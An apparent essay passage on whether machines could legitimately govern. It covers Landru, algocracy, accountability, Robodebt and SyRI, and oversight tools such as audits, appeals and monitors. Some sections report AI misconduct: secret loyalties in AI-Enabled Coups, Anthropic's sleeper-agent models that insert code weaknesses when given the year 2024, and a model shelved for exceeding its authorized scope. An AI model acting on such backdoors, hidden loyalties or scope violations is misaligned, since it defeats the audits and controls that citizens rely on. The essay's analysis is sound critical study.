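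Still, disputed questions can have wrong answers. If a third plan cost the same but provided only three home-care places and no nursery places, everyone who wanted more of both would prefer the plan with four home-care places, whatever value they gave to w. Real budgets contain hundreds of items, which makes wasteful combinations much harder to spot. A machine that forecasts well could find and remove them before people have to choose between helping the old and helping the young.

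## Could a machine have the right to decide for everyone?

A machine may find better policies than people do and still have no right to impose them, just as a skilled gardener has no right to replant a neighbour's garden without asking. Suppose a machine decides well by whatever standard its citizens prefer. The epistemic justification then succeeds on its own terms, but it doesn't settle whether the machine is legitimate.

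### Landru and the referendum

*Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater 2025) starts from a proposal by the philosopher Alexander Guerrero to replace elected politicians with people drawn by lot. Each legislature would handle a single subject, such as farming or tax, and have about 300 members serving three-year terms. Guerrero thinks these members would follow public opinion more closely and make better policy, partly because a lobbyist gains little by buying influence over someone with so little power for so short a time. Slater accepts this for the sake of argument, but points out that if responsiveness and good policy are all that matter, a good enough machine might do better than the lottery on both.

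He calls this machine Landru, after a computer that runs a society in *Star Trek*. It learns what people want from surveys or social media, gives everyone equal weight, and designs legislation. At first it only makes proposals, but they are so much better than the politicians' own that the politicians start adopting all of them. When a politician later departs from Landru's advice, with bad results, angry citizens vote in a referendum to defer to the machine automatically. The politicians are then only expensive intermediaries, so the country gets rid of them.

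Slater grants that Landru's policies are good and that the public would choose them with full information and plenty of time, but he thinks they still lack authorization. If an assistant orders new office furniture without asking, the employer can reasonably feel wronged, even if he was going to order the same furniture later. Slater concedes that the assistant would not wrong an employer who had delegated all such decisions, but thinks the employer may still miss having a part in them.

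The second assistant is the one who resembles Landru after the referendum. The complaint against her is much weaker, and many employers would be delighted with her. Slater therefore needs to explain why the loss matters more for a country than for an office.

Slater finds it in autonomy, which means running one's own life. He follows the philosopher Ben Colburn, who holds that autonomous people decide for themselves what is valuable and live by that decision in a way that makes them responsible for how their lives go. If a perfect tutor chose a woman's job, home and friends, her life might be pleasant, but it would not be autonomous. Slater extends the idea to groups, so that a nation is autonomous if the group as a whole is in charge of its affairs. Landru's citizens have given up that control, even though the results suit them.

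The step from persons to groups is the weakest part of the argument. Slater admits that philosophers disagree about whether a group can be an agent, and he relies mainly on the way people talk, as when they say that the UK voted the Conservatives out in 2024. But millions of people voted for the Conservatives, and it is odd to call them authors of the result. The argument works better if the interest belongs to individual citizens, each of whom wants a say over the rules she must live under. A woman who loses a vote has had such a say, and she can persuade her neighbours before the next one. Under Landru she could still persuade them, and the machine would detect the shift in opinion, but they could not overrule it even if they all agreed with her.

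Slater would let machines draft laws if citizens vote regularly and can find out why the machine prefers its policy to the alternatives. The votes have to be regular because autonomy depends on how people live over a long period, so a single decision to hand over all later decisions is not enough. The reasons matter because people can hardly be responsible for a policy they know nothing about. It is enough if some people can follow the machine's explanation and explain it to the rest. One of his models is Ireland's abortion referendum, in which the electorate voted on a question set by a citizens' assembly.

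He concludes that citizens cannot authorise the decisions of a machine whose reasoning they do not understand. That seems too strong. A patient can authorise an operation if she knows what the surgeon will do, what the risks are and what will happen otherwise, without knowing how medical researchers developed the procedure. Citizens likewise need to know what a policy will do, who will pay for it and what else the government could do. They can often judge these things without following the machine's calculations, but this becomes difficult when the machine is also their only source for those facts.

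### One vote every fifty years

Slater raises a hard case for his own view, in which the country votes once every fifty years on whether to keep Landru. He does not say exactly how often people would need to vote, but he requires that they have more than an occasional say, which seems to rule this out.

If a vote takes place every 50 years and people can vote from the age of 18, nobody under 43 has had a say 25 years after a vote, and nobody under 68 has had one just before the next. A long interval matters less when people have other ways to change things in the meantime. No living American voted on the constitution that the states ratified in 1788, but few people conclude that the American government has no authority. Americans can amend the constitution, though with difficulty, and they hold national elections every two years.

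Shortening the interval would not be enough by itself either. Suppose the country votes on Landru every year but can only keep it or abolish it. A voter who likes 900 of its policies and hates 100 has no way to express that. And if the country dismissed its politicians and officials decades ago, there may be nobody left who knows how to pay the pensions. Like the voters Romer and Rosenthal analysed, people would then approve almost any proposal because the alternative would be so bad.

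A better arrangement might follow Swiss law, under which most federal laws take effect without a popular vote, but 50,000 citizens can force one by signing a petition within 100 days of a law's publication. A country could likewise let Landru's decisions take effect without a vote unless enough citizens petitioned for one. Citizens would not have to study every policy, and those who objected to one could challenge it without waiting decades or rejecting the whole machine.

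With such a power, Landru would be quite close to a government that Slater accepts. He counts voting for representatives as a form of authorization, although people who elect a party approve hundreds of policies at once and understand few of them. If that vote is enough to authorize a government, a vote on the machine every four or five years, with a serious alternative on the ballot, should be enough to authorize Landru. Most of his remaining case against Landru then depends on whether the public can learn the reasons for its decisions.

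### The threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher argues that a decision procedure is legitimate only if people can understand it. His argument applies to machines that advise as well as those that decide. He models it on the philosopher David Estlund's argument about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If good outcomes make a procedure legitimate, and some people know best which outcomes are good, it seems to follow that those people should have most or all of the power.

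Estlund calls this a threat because he rejects the conclusion. In his view, a government must be able to justify its procedures with reasons that are accessible to the people who live under them. Experts may be unable to give such reasons, either because they know more than they can put into words or because nobody else can follow them. Danaher thinks that people who prefer a machine because it finds better answers face the same difficulty, probably in a worse form. His own argument has two premises and a conclusion:

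1. A legitimate procedure for making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits people's opportunities to do either.
3. Reliance on algorithmic systems is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses. People used to group warehouse goods by kind, with books in one place and DVDs in another. Amazon's software assigns each item to any free shelf and tracks its barcode. Everyone understands that the purpose is efficiency, but no worker can find anything without the software. Danaher fears that public decision-making could change in the same way, from systems that are fairly easy to follow to systems that nobody can follow. The example shows dependence more clearly than illegitimacy, since the workers have no obvious right to know where the books are.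 But dependence matters for a government too, because it makes a system hard to give up.

On the first premise, Danaher thinks people must be able to examine and criticise the factors a tax system uses to pick out likely evaders, not just know that it picks them out. They need not follow every line of code. He argues that respect for citizens as moral equals rules out coercing them merely on the government's assurance that its system is usually right.

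The second premise is true of some systems and false of others. Danaher gives three reasons why understandable systems are hard to get: companies and agencies keep their methods secret, systems that learn from data often cannot explain their output, and each program interacts with many others. None of these was much of a problem in Wieliczka, where residents voted on the projects themselves and anyone can check the published calculation. A government can partly avoid the threat by choosing a machine like Wieliczka's.

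*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights. For example, a woman who loses a benefit and cannot learn which fact counted against her has no way to show that the fact is wrong. Not knowing exactly why a traffic light changed matters much less. This view seems right, and it makes Danaher's first premise easier to apply, because an explanation then has to be good enough for people to use their rights.

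Algorithms can help an understaffed tax office find evaders. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that they can also protect minorities from unconscious bias by limiting officials' discretion, although programmers can build the same bias into software. Danaher therefore considers four ways to keep the systems while restoring people's understanding of them, and he finds problems with each.

Human reviewers could check the output only where humans can understand it, and even then most citizens would have to rely on specialists, which brings back rule by experts. Drugs or implants that make people cleverer, which Danaher himself had proposed in 2013, might raise ordinary citizens to the level of experts, but not to that of a system that sorts billions of records. Citizens could also turn cameras and sensors on the authorities, a practice called sousveillance (watching from below), but this would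 give them more data without more understanding.

Finally, everyone could have a personal algorithm to interpret the other algorithms. Danaher objects that companies and governments control the large datasets, that specialists would have to build these assistants, and that people might defer to the assistants. He notes that top chess players could be worse partners for a computer because they were too inclined to second-guess it. He also considers merging people with machines, but finds the idea fanciful and doubts that individual moral agents would survive it.

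He concludes, rather pessimistically, that a legal right to review, combined with some form of enhancement, may be the most workable answer. The personal assistant looks less fanciful than it did when he wrote, since anyone with a phone can now ask a language model what a bill would do. This helps people understand a policy more than it helps them understand the machine that chose it, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for a decision that isn't the real one.

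### Reasons that people can see

The philosopher Thomas Christiano makes a related argument from equality. He holds that a just society must treat people as equals in a way they can see. People disagree about what justice requires, make mistakes, and tend to misread one another's interests, so they cannot assume a decision was fair. Christiano thinks democracy has authority because only democracy treats people as equals publicly.

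Other political theorists have applied this principle of publicity to machine learning in courts and public offices. They argue that an official decision is legitimate only if it serves the ends that the democratic lawmaker chose, rests on reasons that connect the case to those ends, and lets the people concerned see those reasons. A system that learns from past cases can easily fail the last two conditions. Suppose it refuses a man a training course because people with similar records rarely found work afterwards. The statistic may be accurate, but it is about other people, and it may not be a legal ground for refusal. He may also be unable to find out which similarities counted.

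Human officials also hide their motives, and sometimes do not know them. But an official can be required to give a reason that a court can test against the law, even if the real motive was different. If a machine's stated reasons could pass the same test, the difference between officials and machines would shrink.

The argument concerns applying laws, whereas machine-government would make choices that laws normally settle. The machine would have no earlier decision by a lawmaker to follow, so the relevant reasons would be the citizens' own preferences and the rule for combining them. Simple machines do well by this standard. In Wieliczka, anyone could see that each voter had the same 313 złoty. If a machine like Landru transformed people's wishes by a method nobody could follow, its citizens would have to take their equality on trust.

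### What for, how, and by whom

In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar gives a more general reason why good results are not enough. He studies systems such as search engines and social networks, which shape how people deal with one another. He asks three questions about anyone who governs: what they do with their power, how they use it, and whether they have a right to it.

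Suppose A governs B, C and D and pursues good ends. If nothing limits how A acts, A could still interfere wrongly with B later, so B is not free. If A alone decides which ends are good, B is not A's equal, and the group does not govern itself. Procedures that B can enforce against A help with these problems because they give B some power over A.

But good procedures do not show that A should be the one who governs. Lazar's example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. He thinks the board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but that it lacks authority because Facebook created it unilaterally. In his view, the right to govern has to come from the community being governed, through democratic procedures.

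Landru's good policies answer only Lazar's first question, and the referendum partly answers the third. The question of how the machine uses its power is harder to answer if the machine learns from data. People usually limit power by rules, but such a machine may not follow any rule that a court could read. Lazar describes how the AI company Anthropic trained its chatbot Claude on a written "constitution". The principles in the first version overlapped and conflicted, with no order of priority, so the model did most of the interpreting.

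Lazar bases procedural legitimacy directly on liberty, equality and collective self-determination, not simply on government by rules. A machine without readable rules might therefore qualify if the people under it could challenge its decisions, limit its reach and hold someone to account. This is a reasonable extension of the idea, but it is harder to enforce. A court can compare a single decision with a rule, but without a rule it might have to look for patterns in thousands of decisions, and many people may have suffered by then.

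Lazar also imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual city whose software makes forbidden acts impossible. Its residents cannot steal, hit anyone or send a message the designers disallow. Because nobody there can disobey, the common philosophical question of whether people have a duty to obey the state does not arise. The designers still need a right to choose what is possible, so Lazar concludes that a theory of authority has to cover more than giving and enforcing orders.

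The same applies to a machine that carries out its own decisions, like the motor on the library window. When the British government introduced a local tax, the poll tax, in 1989 and 1990, millions of people did not pay, which helped persuade the government to abandon it. If software had taken the money from their accounts, they would have lost one way to resist a decision without waiting for the next election.

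### A ruler who is nobody's neighbour

In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman uses a more powerful machine to test what people value about democracy. His "algocrat" has read everything ever digitised and governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good. It knows what citizens want, but unlike Landru, it can set their wishes aside when it finds them unreasonable.

Lechterman argues that if the algocrat reliably protected rights and reduced injustice better than any parliament, people who value democracy only for its results would have a moral obligation to hand over power.

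Others value democracy because it is part of treating one another as equals. When a king or a party elite rules, unequal power suggests that some people are wiser or worthier than the rest. Lechterman doubts that this argument works against the algocrat, which is not a member of society, receives no privileges and is indisputably cleverer than everyone. He is probably right that ranking below it would not be humiliating in the way ranking below a duke is. But equality also concerns power, and citizens who cannot limit or remove the algocrat lack the control over their ruler that Lazar considers part of equality. The people who build and maintain the machine are also members of society, and may gain a good deal of status from their work.

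Lechterman thinks the remaining objection may be alienation. People want to see their social world as something they made, and they could not fully do so if a machine arranged it for them, however well. He is unsure how much this matters and thinks many people may accept alienation in exchange for a large reduction in injustice. They could have good reason to, since a parent whose child is hungry, for example, has little cause to care whether a person or a machine wrote the policy.

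But the trade is necessary only if the algocrat's benefits depend on its making the final decision. A machine that can find such good policies can also propose them to voters. Voters would reject some of the proposals, and the benefits of those policies are all that people would lose by keeping the final decision themselves.

### Sætra's defence of an AI technocracy

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, defends giving a machine the power to make policy. He argues that politics should first establish a society's basic values and then adopt the policies that serve them best, and that AI should have the power to find and enact those policies in areas where it does so better than people. To set technical questions aside, he imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. Nobody understands how it works, but it has outperformed human experts in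 rigorous tests and made no major errors. He does not believe that the AI of his time could fill this role, and he leaves out problems such as bias and privacy. He then answers five objections.

The first is Aristotle's idea that people need political activity to live well. Sætra replies that Aristotle also praised the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and that few people are politically active now. He adds that debates about basic values might be easier to join than today's politics. This is convincing for people with no interest in politics, but less convincing for a woman who ignores the council for thirty years and then wants to do more than discuss values because it plans a road past her house.

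Sætra considers the objection that people will not regard a government as legitimate if they take no part in it. He answers that everyone would be equally free to debate the society's direction and equally excluded from making policy, and that some philosophers think legitimacy depends on results. He also suggests that people could help design the algorithms, as they did at 412 Food Rescue. But he words the objection as a claim about what people will accept, so an opinion poll could refute it. Lazar's objection would stand even if every citizen accepted the machine. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, find that theorists of automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance.

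Both of Sætra's answers also depend on separating values from policy, which is hard to do. The town that had to choose between home-care and nursery places already valued both. A machine making that choice would decide how much each value counts, while leaving it to the citizens would return them to everyday politics. Sætra accepts that technical questions are also political.

One objection is that computers should not make decisions that affect people's lives and wellbeing. He points out that this would rule out even brake assistance in cars, which is a good answer to such a sweeping claim. But everyone in a car wants it to stop in time, and the claim is more plausible for decisions that people disagree about.

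Sætra is less convincing about transparency. He argues that if nobody hides anything, a decision is transparent by definition, even if people find it hard to understand. By that definition, a contract would be transparent to someone who cannot read the language. He argues more convincingly that people can judge a policy by its results, as politicians already do with economists' advice. This works for traffic lights, whose results are quick and visible, but it works poorly for a pension reform whose effects take forty years to appear.

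The fifth objection is that it would be unclear who is accountable for the machine's decisions. Sætra proposes holding its producers responsible or having a human council supervise it. A law can always name somebody to take the blame, but that person may have had no power to prevent the mistake.

Much of this defence rests on a comparison with governments as they are. Few people take part in politics beyond voting, hardly anyone understands how the whole tax system works, and ministers depend on experts whose reasoning they cannot check. Sætra claims only that switching to a machine would be desirable if it were more efficient and political life otherwise stayed the same. Danaher holds that existing opacity is no reason to accept a more serious form of it. Still, the comparison is fair, and anyone who condemns a machine as obscure should also ask how much voters know about existing governments.

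Voters have one power that requires very little understanding, which is to remove the government. A woman who knows nothing about monetary policy can see that her rent has doubled and vote for the opposition, which is ready to take over if enough people do the same. This power is crude, and she may blame the wrong people, but it gives her some control over rulers who know much more than she does.

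Sætra's conditions would preserve part of this hold. He requires that people control the society's basic goals, that someone supervises the machine, and that there are backup arrangements in case it fails or people want to use it less. He notes that the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted many systems trained on normal behaviour. According to a University of Oslo page on his work, people may need new and stronger arguments for human involvement in politics if it really matters to them. Lechterman reaches much the same conclusion from the algocrat.

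### If citizens can approve, amend and revoke

Suppose a town's citizens approve a machine and its objective before it starts, can change any of its decisions by petition and vote, and can dismiss it. The machine could still make decisions rather than only give advice, with its decisions taking effect unless enough people objected. The Swiss parliament likewise makes laws even though citizens can overturn them.

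Slater's objection then no longer applies, provided that people know what they are approving. Lazar's question about who has the right to govern is also answered, because the community has authorised the machine and can withdraw its permission. Sætra's first two objections become much weaker, since people can take part whenever they care enough. The power to amend also reduces the alienation that concerns Lechterman, because citizens have some share in a decision that they could have changed but chose to leave alone.

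The three powers leave other objections unanswered. A majority can keep approving a machine that treats a minority badly. A man who is refused something without a reason is not helped by knowing that 60% of his neighbours like the system. The publicity argument and Danaher's concern about understanding therefore need separate remedies, such as stated reasons and a right of appeal. The three powers also do not directly help people without a vote, such as children.

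A town can realistically dismiss the machine only if somebody else can run the town afterwards. Officials who have not drawn up a budget for twenty years may be as lost without the software as Amazon's warehouse workers. The town would have to keep people in practice, perhaps by having a council draft every fifth budget, and pay them for work that the machine does better. Landru's country saved that money by getting rid of its politicians, but could then no longer reverse the decision.

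## Who answers for a machine's decisions, and who controls the machine?

A town can approve a machine, keep the power to remove it, and still have nobody to blame when a decision harms people. Suppose the machine cancels the last night bus because few residents rated it highly, and the hospital's cleaners, who rarely answer surveys, can no longer get home. The council approved the machine's objective without foreseeing this decision, and the engineers who chose the aggregation rule had no influence over the ratings. Residents can question an official in public, vote out a councillor and have someone prosecuted for taking bribes. They can't punish the machine, because it has no job or money to lose and prison would not affect it.

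### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem a responsibility gap. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. The makers of a machine that learns from data can't fully predict or control it, so it may make decisions that nobody is responsible for. Capriati's autonomous machine fits this description because its behaviour is hard for people to predict.

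But the law makes a tiger's keeper pay when it bites someone, even though he can't predict whom it will bite. Similarly, a council that knowingly hands decisions to an unpredictable machine takes a risk with other people's lives and can answer for it. The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap, because he thinks the usual ways of holding people responsible can adapt to new technology.

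That reply works well for compensation but less well for blame. If the council took every reasonable precaution, punishing it for the loss of the night bus would mean punishing it for bad luck. Danaher calls this a "retribution gap", in which victims want somebody punished but nobody deserves it. A town that compensates the cleaners and restores the bus has arguably done most of what matters. The loss of deterrence is more serious, because an official who might be dismissed has a reason to be careful.

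In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue that a human must remain answerable for certain government decisions, however good the machine's output is. They call these decisions the "non-delegable core". Keeping a human answerable would at least give residents somebody to question about them.

### How averaging produced debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how hard it can be to hold people to account even when the machine is simple. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used software to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. Those benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight. The Federal Court explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that the software took income recorded by the tax office, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. The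 parties called this income averaging.

For example, a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her A$13,000 averages out at A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, the software calculates an overpayment of

$$13 \times 0.5 \times (500 - 100) = 2{,}600$$

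dollars, although she owes nothing. The method is reliable for people with a steady income, but many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. They could correct the figure with payslips or bank statements, sometimes from years earlier. If they sent nothing, the average stood.

The government wrongly demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. In 2017, Felicity de Somerville lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

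The scheme was unlawful because an average income does not show that a person was overpaid in a particular fortnight. The government admitted during the case that it had no proper legal basis for these debts. The court declared them invalid where officials had relied on averaging without other evidence of a steady income.

Stopping the scheme took more than four years. By Christmas 2016 the government was sending over 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by a financial regulator, notes that public criticism was already heavy by then. The government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato. It agreed to refund the money in 2020.

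### Who was responsible for Robodebt?

In the 2021 judgment, the judge wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. But he found little evidence that they actually knew the system was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) was harsher. It found that the 2015 proposal to Cabinet was misleading, although the need for new legislation had come up early that year. It also found that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

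The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. A former High Court judge, appointed in December 2024 to reconsider that decision, concluded that an investigation was in the public interest (Monash Lens, *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*). In March, NACC (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department's officers while they prepared the Cabinet submission. The other had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, and referred nobody for criminal charges. In June, eleven years after the scheme began, a court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million (The New Daily, *Robodebt settlement approved*,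 2026).

Averaging is simple arithmetic and its errors were predictable, so none of this was a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. It is closer to what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands" in 1980, where so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for any one of them. Many people would also contribute to a machine-government's decisions, and those decisions would be harder to predict.

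### The Dutch case

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, linked records on matters such as work, tax, housing and debts to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Robodebt's victims received a letter, but people whom SyRI marked as worth investigating weren't automatically told. The government kept the risk model secret, partly because it feared that people would adapt their behaviour to it.

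On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and did not forbid governments to use algorithms for it. But it found the system too opaque for anyone to check, and concluded that the law therefore did not fairly balance its benefits against the intrusion into people's lives. The government did not appeal.

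These cases show how governments behave when a machine is wrong or secret, but not whether a machine-government would weigh preferences fairly, because neither system weighed any. In Australia, people could check the software's figure against a payslip. The hospital cleaners have nothing similar to prove that the decision about their bus was wrong, so correcting it could take longer. But most of Robodebt's targets had little money or influence, while a bad decision for a whole town would also affect its lawyers and journalists, who could press for a correction.

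### Five ways to steer a machine

In both cases the government controlled the system. Several people and companies could each control part of a machine-government, and a small change by any of them could alter the result. When the town added up its residents' ratings of a park, a bus line and a pool, the bus line won with 741 points and the pool came second with 724. Each of the following changes would have made the pool win.

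| Who makes the change | What they do | Bus line | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever sets the objective | Deducts points for running costs, 30 for the bus line and 10 for the pool | 711 | 714 |
| Whoever chooses the aggregation rule | Compares the lowest ratings instead of the sums | 3 | 4 |
| Whoever supplies the data | Loses the answers of four park supporters | 705 | 708 |
| Whoever owns the model | Issues an update that predicts half a point less for the bus line from each park supporter | 723.5 | 724 |

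Each of these changes could have an innocent explanation, such as a need to cut running costs, a lost file, or a routine model update. Residents who saw only the final scores would have no reason to suspect anything.

The person who can switch the machine off has a different kind of power. A mayor who wants a park could suspend the machine for maintenance whenever it was about to choose something else. The machine would still make every decision that took effect, but the mayor would choose which ones did.

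The owner of the model is probably the hardest to check. Engin and colleagues point out that a regulator can require transparency without being able to tell whether a system is transparent. They also warn that a state that relies on privately controlled computing power and data may lack both the ability and the legitimacy to govern. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss the more extreme danger that developers could give an AI system secret loyalties, so that it appears to serve a government while helping someone else take power.

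Even an honest owner may have trouble keeping a machine within its limits. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

### Would the state still need its citizens?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control even if nobody plots to take it and no machine rebels. States have usually served people partly because they needed them to work and pay taxes, and to act as soldiers, police officers and clerks. Citizens who can strike or refuse to fight therefore have some power even where their votes count for little.

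If AI takes over most of this work, a government can tax the companies that own the machines and use automated forces that never refuse an order. Elections might continue, but rulers would have less reason to respect the results. Competition would make the change hard to resist, because a country that kept people in these roles could fall behind one that didn't. Economic and cultural changes could add to the effect, for example if rich AI companies lobbied for weaker rules and machines produced most of what people read. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could become permanent.

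Countries that live on oil money offer a partial test. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that they tend to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and concluded in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals had not generally made them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, but it still needs workers and soldiers, so it can't show what would happen to a state that needed neither.

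Many governments also support people who are too old or ill to work, because voters and courts insist on it. This shows that a state can serve people whose labour it doesn't need, although it does need their relatives' labour. Another reply is that people with trustworthy AI advisers would notice what was happening and vote to stop it. That might work if they acted early, but noticing the problem wouldn't remove the competition between countries. If human owners kept control of the machines, people as a whole would not lose power to AI, but a few would rule the rest.

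The incentives in this argument are plausible, but nobody knows how strong they would be. A machine-government's objective would be to serve citizens whether or not the state needed them, but somebody could still change that objective. Citizens with no other power would depend on that person's goodwill.

### Published rules, appeals and audits

The Royal Commission recommended that departments tell people when they use automated decisions, explain the process in plain language, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. Publishing the rules and algorithms would reveal a deduction for running costs but not four missing answers, and a half-point shift would be very hard to find in a model with billions of internal numbers.

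A town could also publish every anonymous ballot so that residents could check that their own was included and repeat the count. But this would make it easier to sell votes. With 64 projects to choose from, as in Wieliczka, a voter could approve the buyer's project along with an unusual combination of projects that had no chance of winning. The buyer could then look for that combination in the published list before paying.

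A right of appeal can correct mistakes for the people who use it. Aged Care Guide counted 92 aged-care decisions that were upheld on review, 132 that were changed or set aside, and another 215 reviews that people withdrew. These figures don't measure the error rate among people who never appealed.

Individual appeals can also succeed without changing the system. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme continued. The Royal Commission therefore recommended publishing important tribunal rulings and bringing them to senior officials' attention. The class action had a wider effect because it covered about 648,000 people, but it depended on a law firm that took the case without a guarantee of payment. The judge doubted that anyone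 else would have funded it.

Independent auditors could test the machine without waiting for a complaint. They could give it invented ratings for which they know the correct result, or compare its predictions with what residents say when asked. But a machine can pass such tests and still misbehave later. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and an auditor who never tried 2024 in the prompt would have missed it.

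Auditors also depend on honest answers, which the Ombudsman did not get in 2017. The Royal Commission had proposed a body to audit automated decisions, but in November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation, was still calling for mandatory audits and an independent regulator. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) reports that a bill that would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions and explain them was still before the lower house.

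### Overrides and expiry dates

After Robodebt, Australia removed human override from another system, an algorithm that now determines how much home care older people receive and how urgently they need it. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that in November 2025 the assessors who interview these people lost the power to change the algorithm's results.

Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that in October 2026 the Ombudsman found the system had led to unfair outcomes and recommended letting assessors override its mistakes. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes the complaint of a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. The Ombudsman's investigation did not test the algorithm's clinical accuracy, so it can't show whether assessors would make fewer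 mistakes overall, but they can notice when a result makes no sense for the person they are assessing.

The evidence on deference suggests that an override helps only if people are willing and able to use it. An override on collective decisions also gives whoever holds it a great deal of power. An official who could replace the bus line with the park would have as much influence as the mayor who controls the switch. It would be safer if officials could suspend a decision and publish their reasons, and residents then voted on it.

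An expiry date ends the machine's mandate unless people renew it. Unlike an appeal or an override, it works even if nobody has noticed a mistake. If Robodebt had needed parliament's approval again after two years, the government would have had to defend it in 2017. Renewal can become routine, though. The United States Congress set some surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005 and then extended several of them repeatedly until 2020. An expiry date also comes too late to help the cleaners who lose their bus a month after the vote.

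### Automating the oversight

James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist, thinks these older methods can't keep up. In *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance*, Hughes (2018) argues that when a government automates its work, citizens need to automate their oversight too. He wants software that helps people monitor those in power and also debate, organise and make decisions together. He also wants people to enhance their own minds, eventually by connecting their brains to machines. He treats free speech, free association and elections as preconditions, so his proposal would add to ordinary democracy without replacing it.

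Some of the software already existed when Hughes wrote. Helsinki published its council's decisions in a form that an app could search, so residents could hear about the ones that affected them. Hughes also mentions a chatbot that was said to have overturned 160,000 parking tickets. But the US Federal Trade Commission later took action against the chatbot's maker, DoNotPay, for claiming that its service could replace a human lawyer.

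Automated monitors could check every decision, which no group of volunteers could do, but they would also raise false alarms. If a machine makes 10,000 decisions a year, somebody has tampered with 10 of them, and a monitor catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest, the monitor will produce about 209 warnings. People will have to investigate all of these to find the nine that are real.

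The monitors also need to be independent. If they run on the same company's model as the government's machine, they may miss the same errors, or the company could steer both. Using different suppliers would reduce this risk, and so would public funding for groups that could not otherwise afford a monitor. Hughes's brain connections are far too speculative to rely on, and even if they worked, rich people could probably buy them first.

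### Losing the skill to take decisions back

All these safeguards need people who can recognise a bad decision and make a better one. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation in industrial plants. Machines do the routine work and leave emergencies to people, who then lack the practice they need to handle them.

A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues suggests that experienced people may lose some of their skill within months of starting to use AI. Doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI assistance was introduced. After they began using it, they found growths in only 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. Other things may have changed at the same time, so the study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline.

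A town can lose skills faster than its officials forget them, because some officials leave. If 8% of the staff who once planned bus routes by hand leave each year and nobody trains replacements, 72% will remain after four years and 19% after twenty. A vote to take the decisions back from the machine is therefore much more useful after four years than after twenty, and by then the remaining staff may need time to relearn the work.
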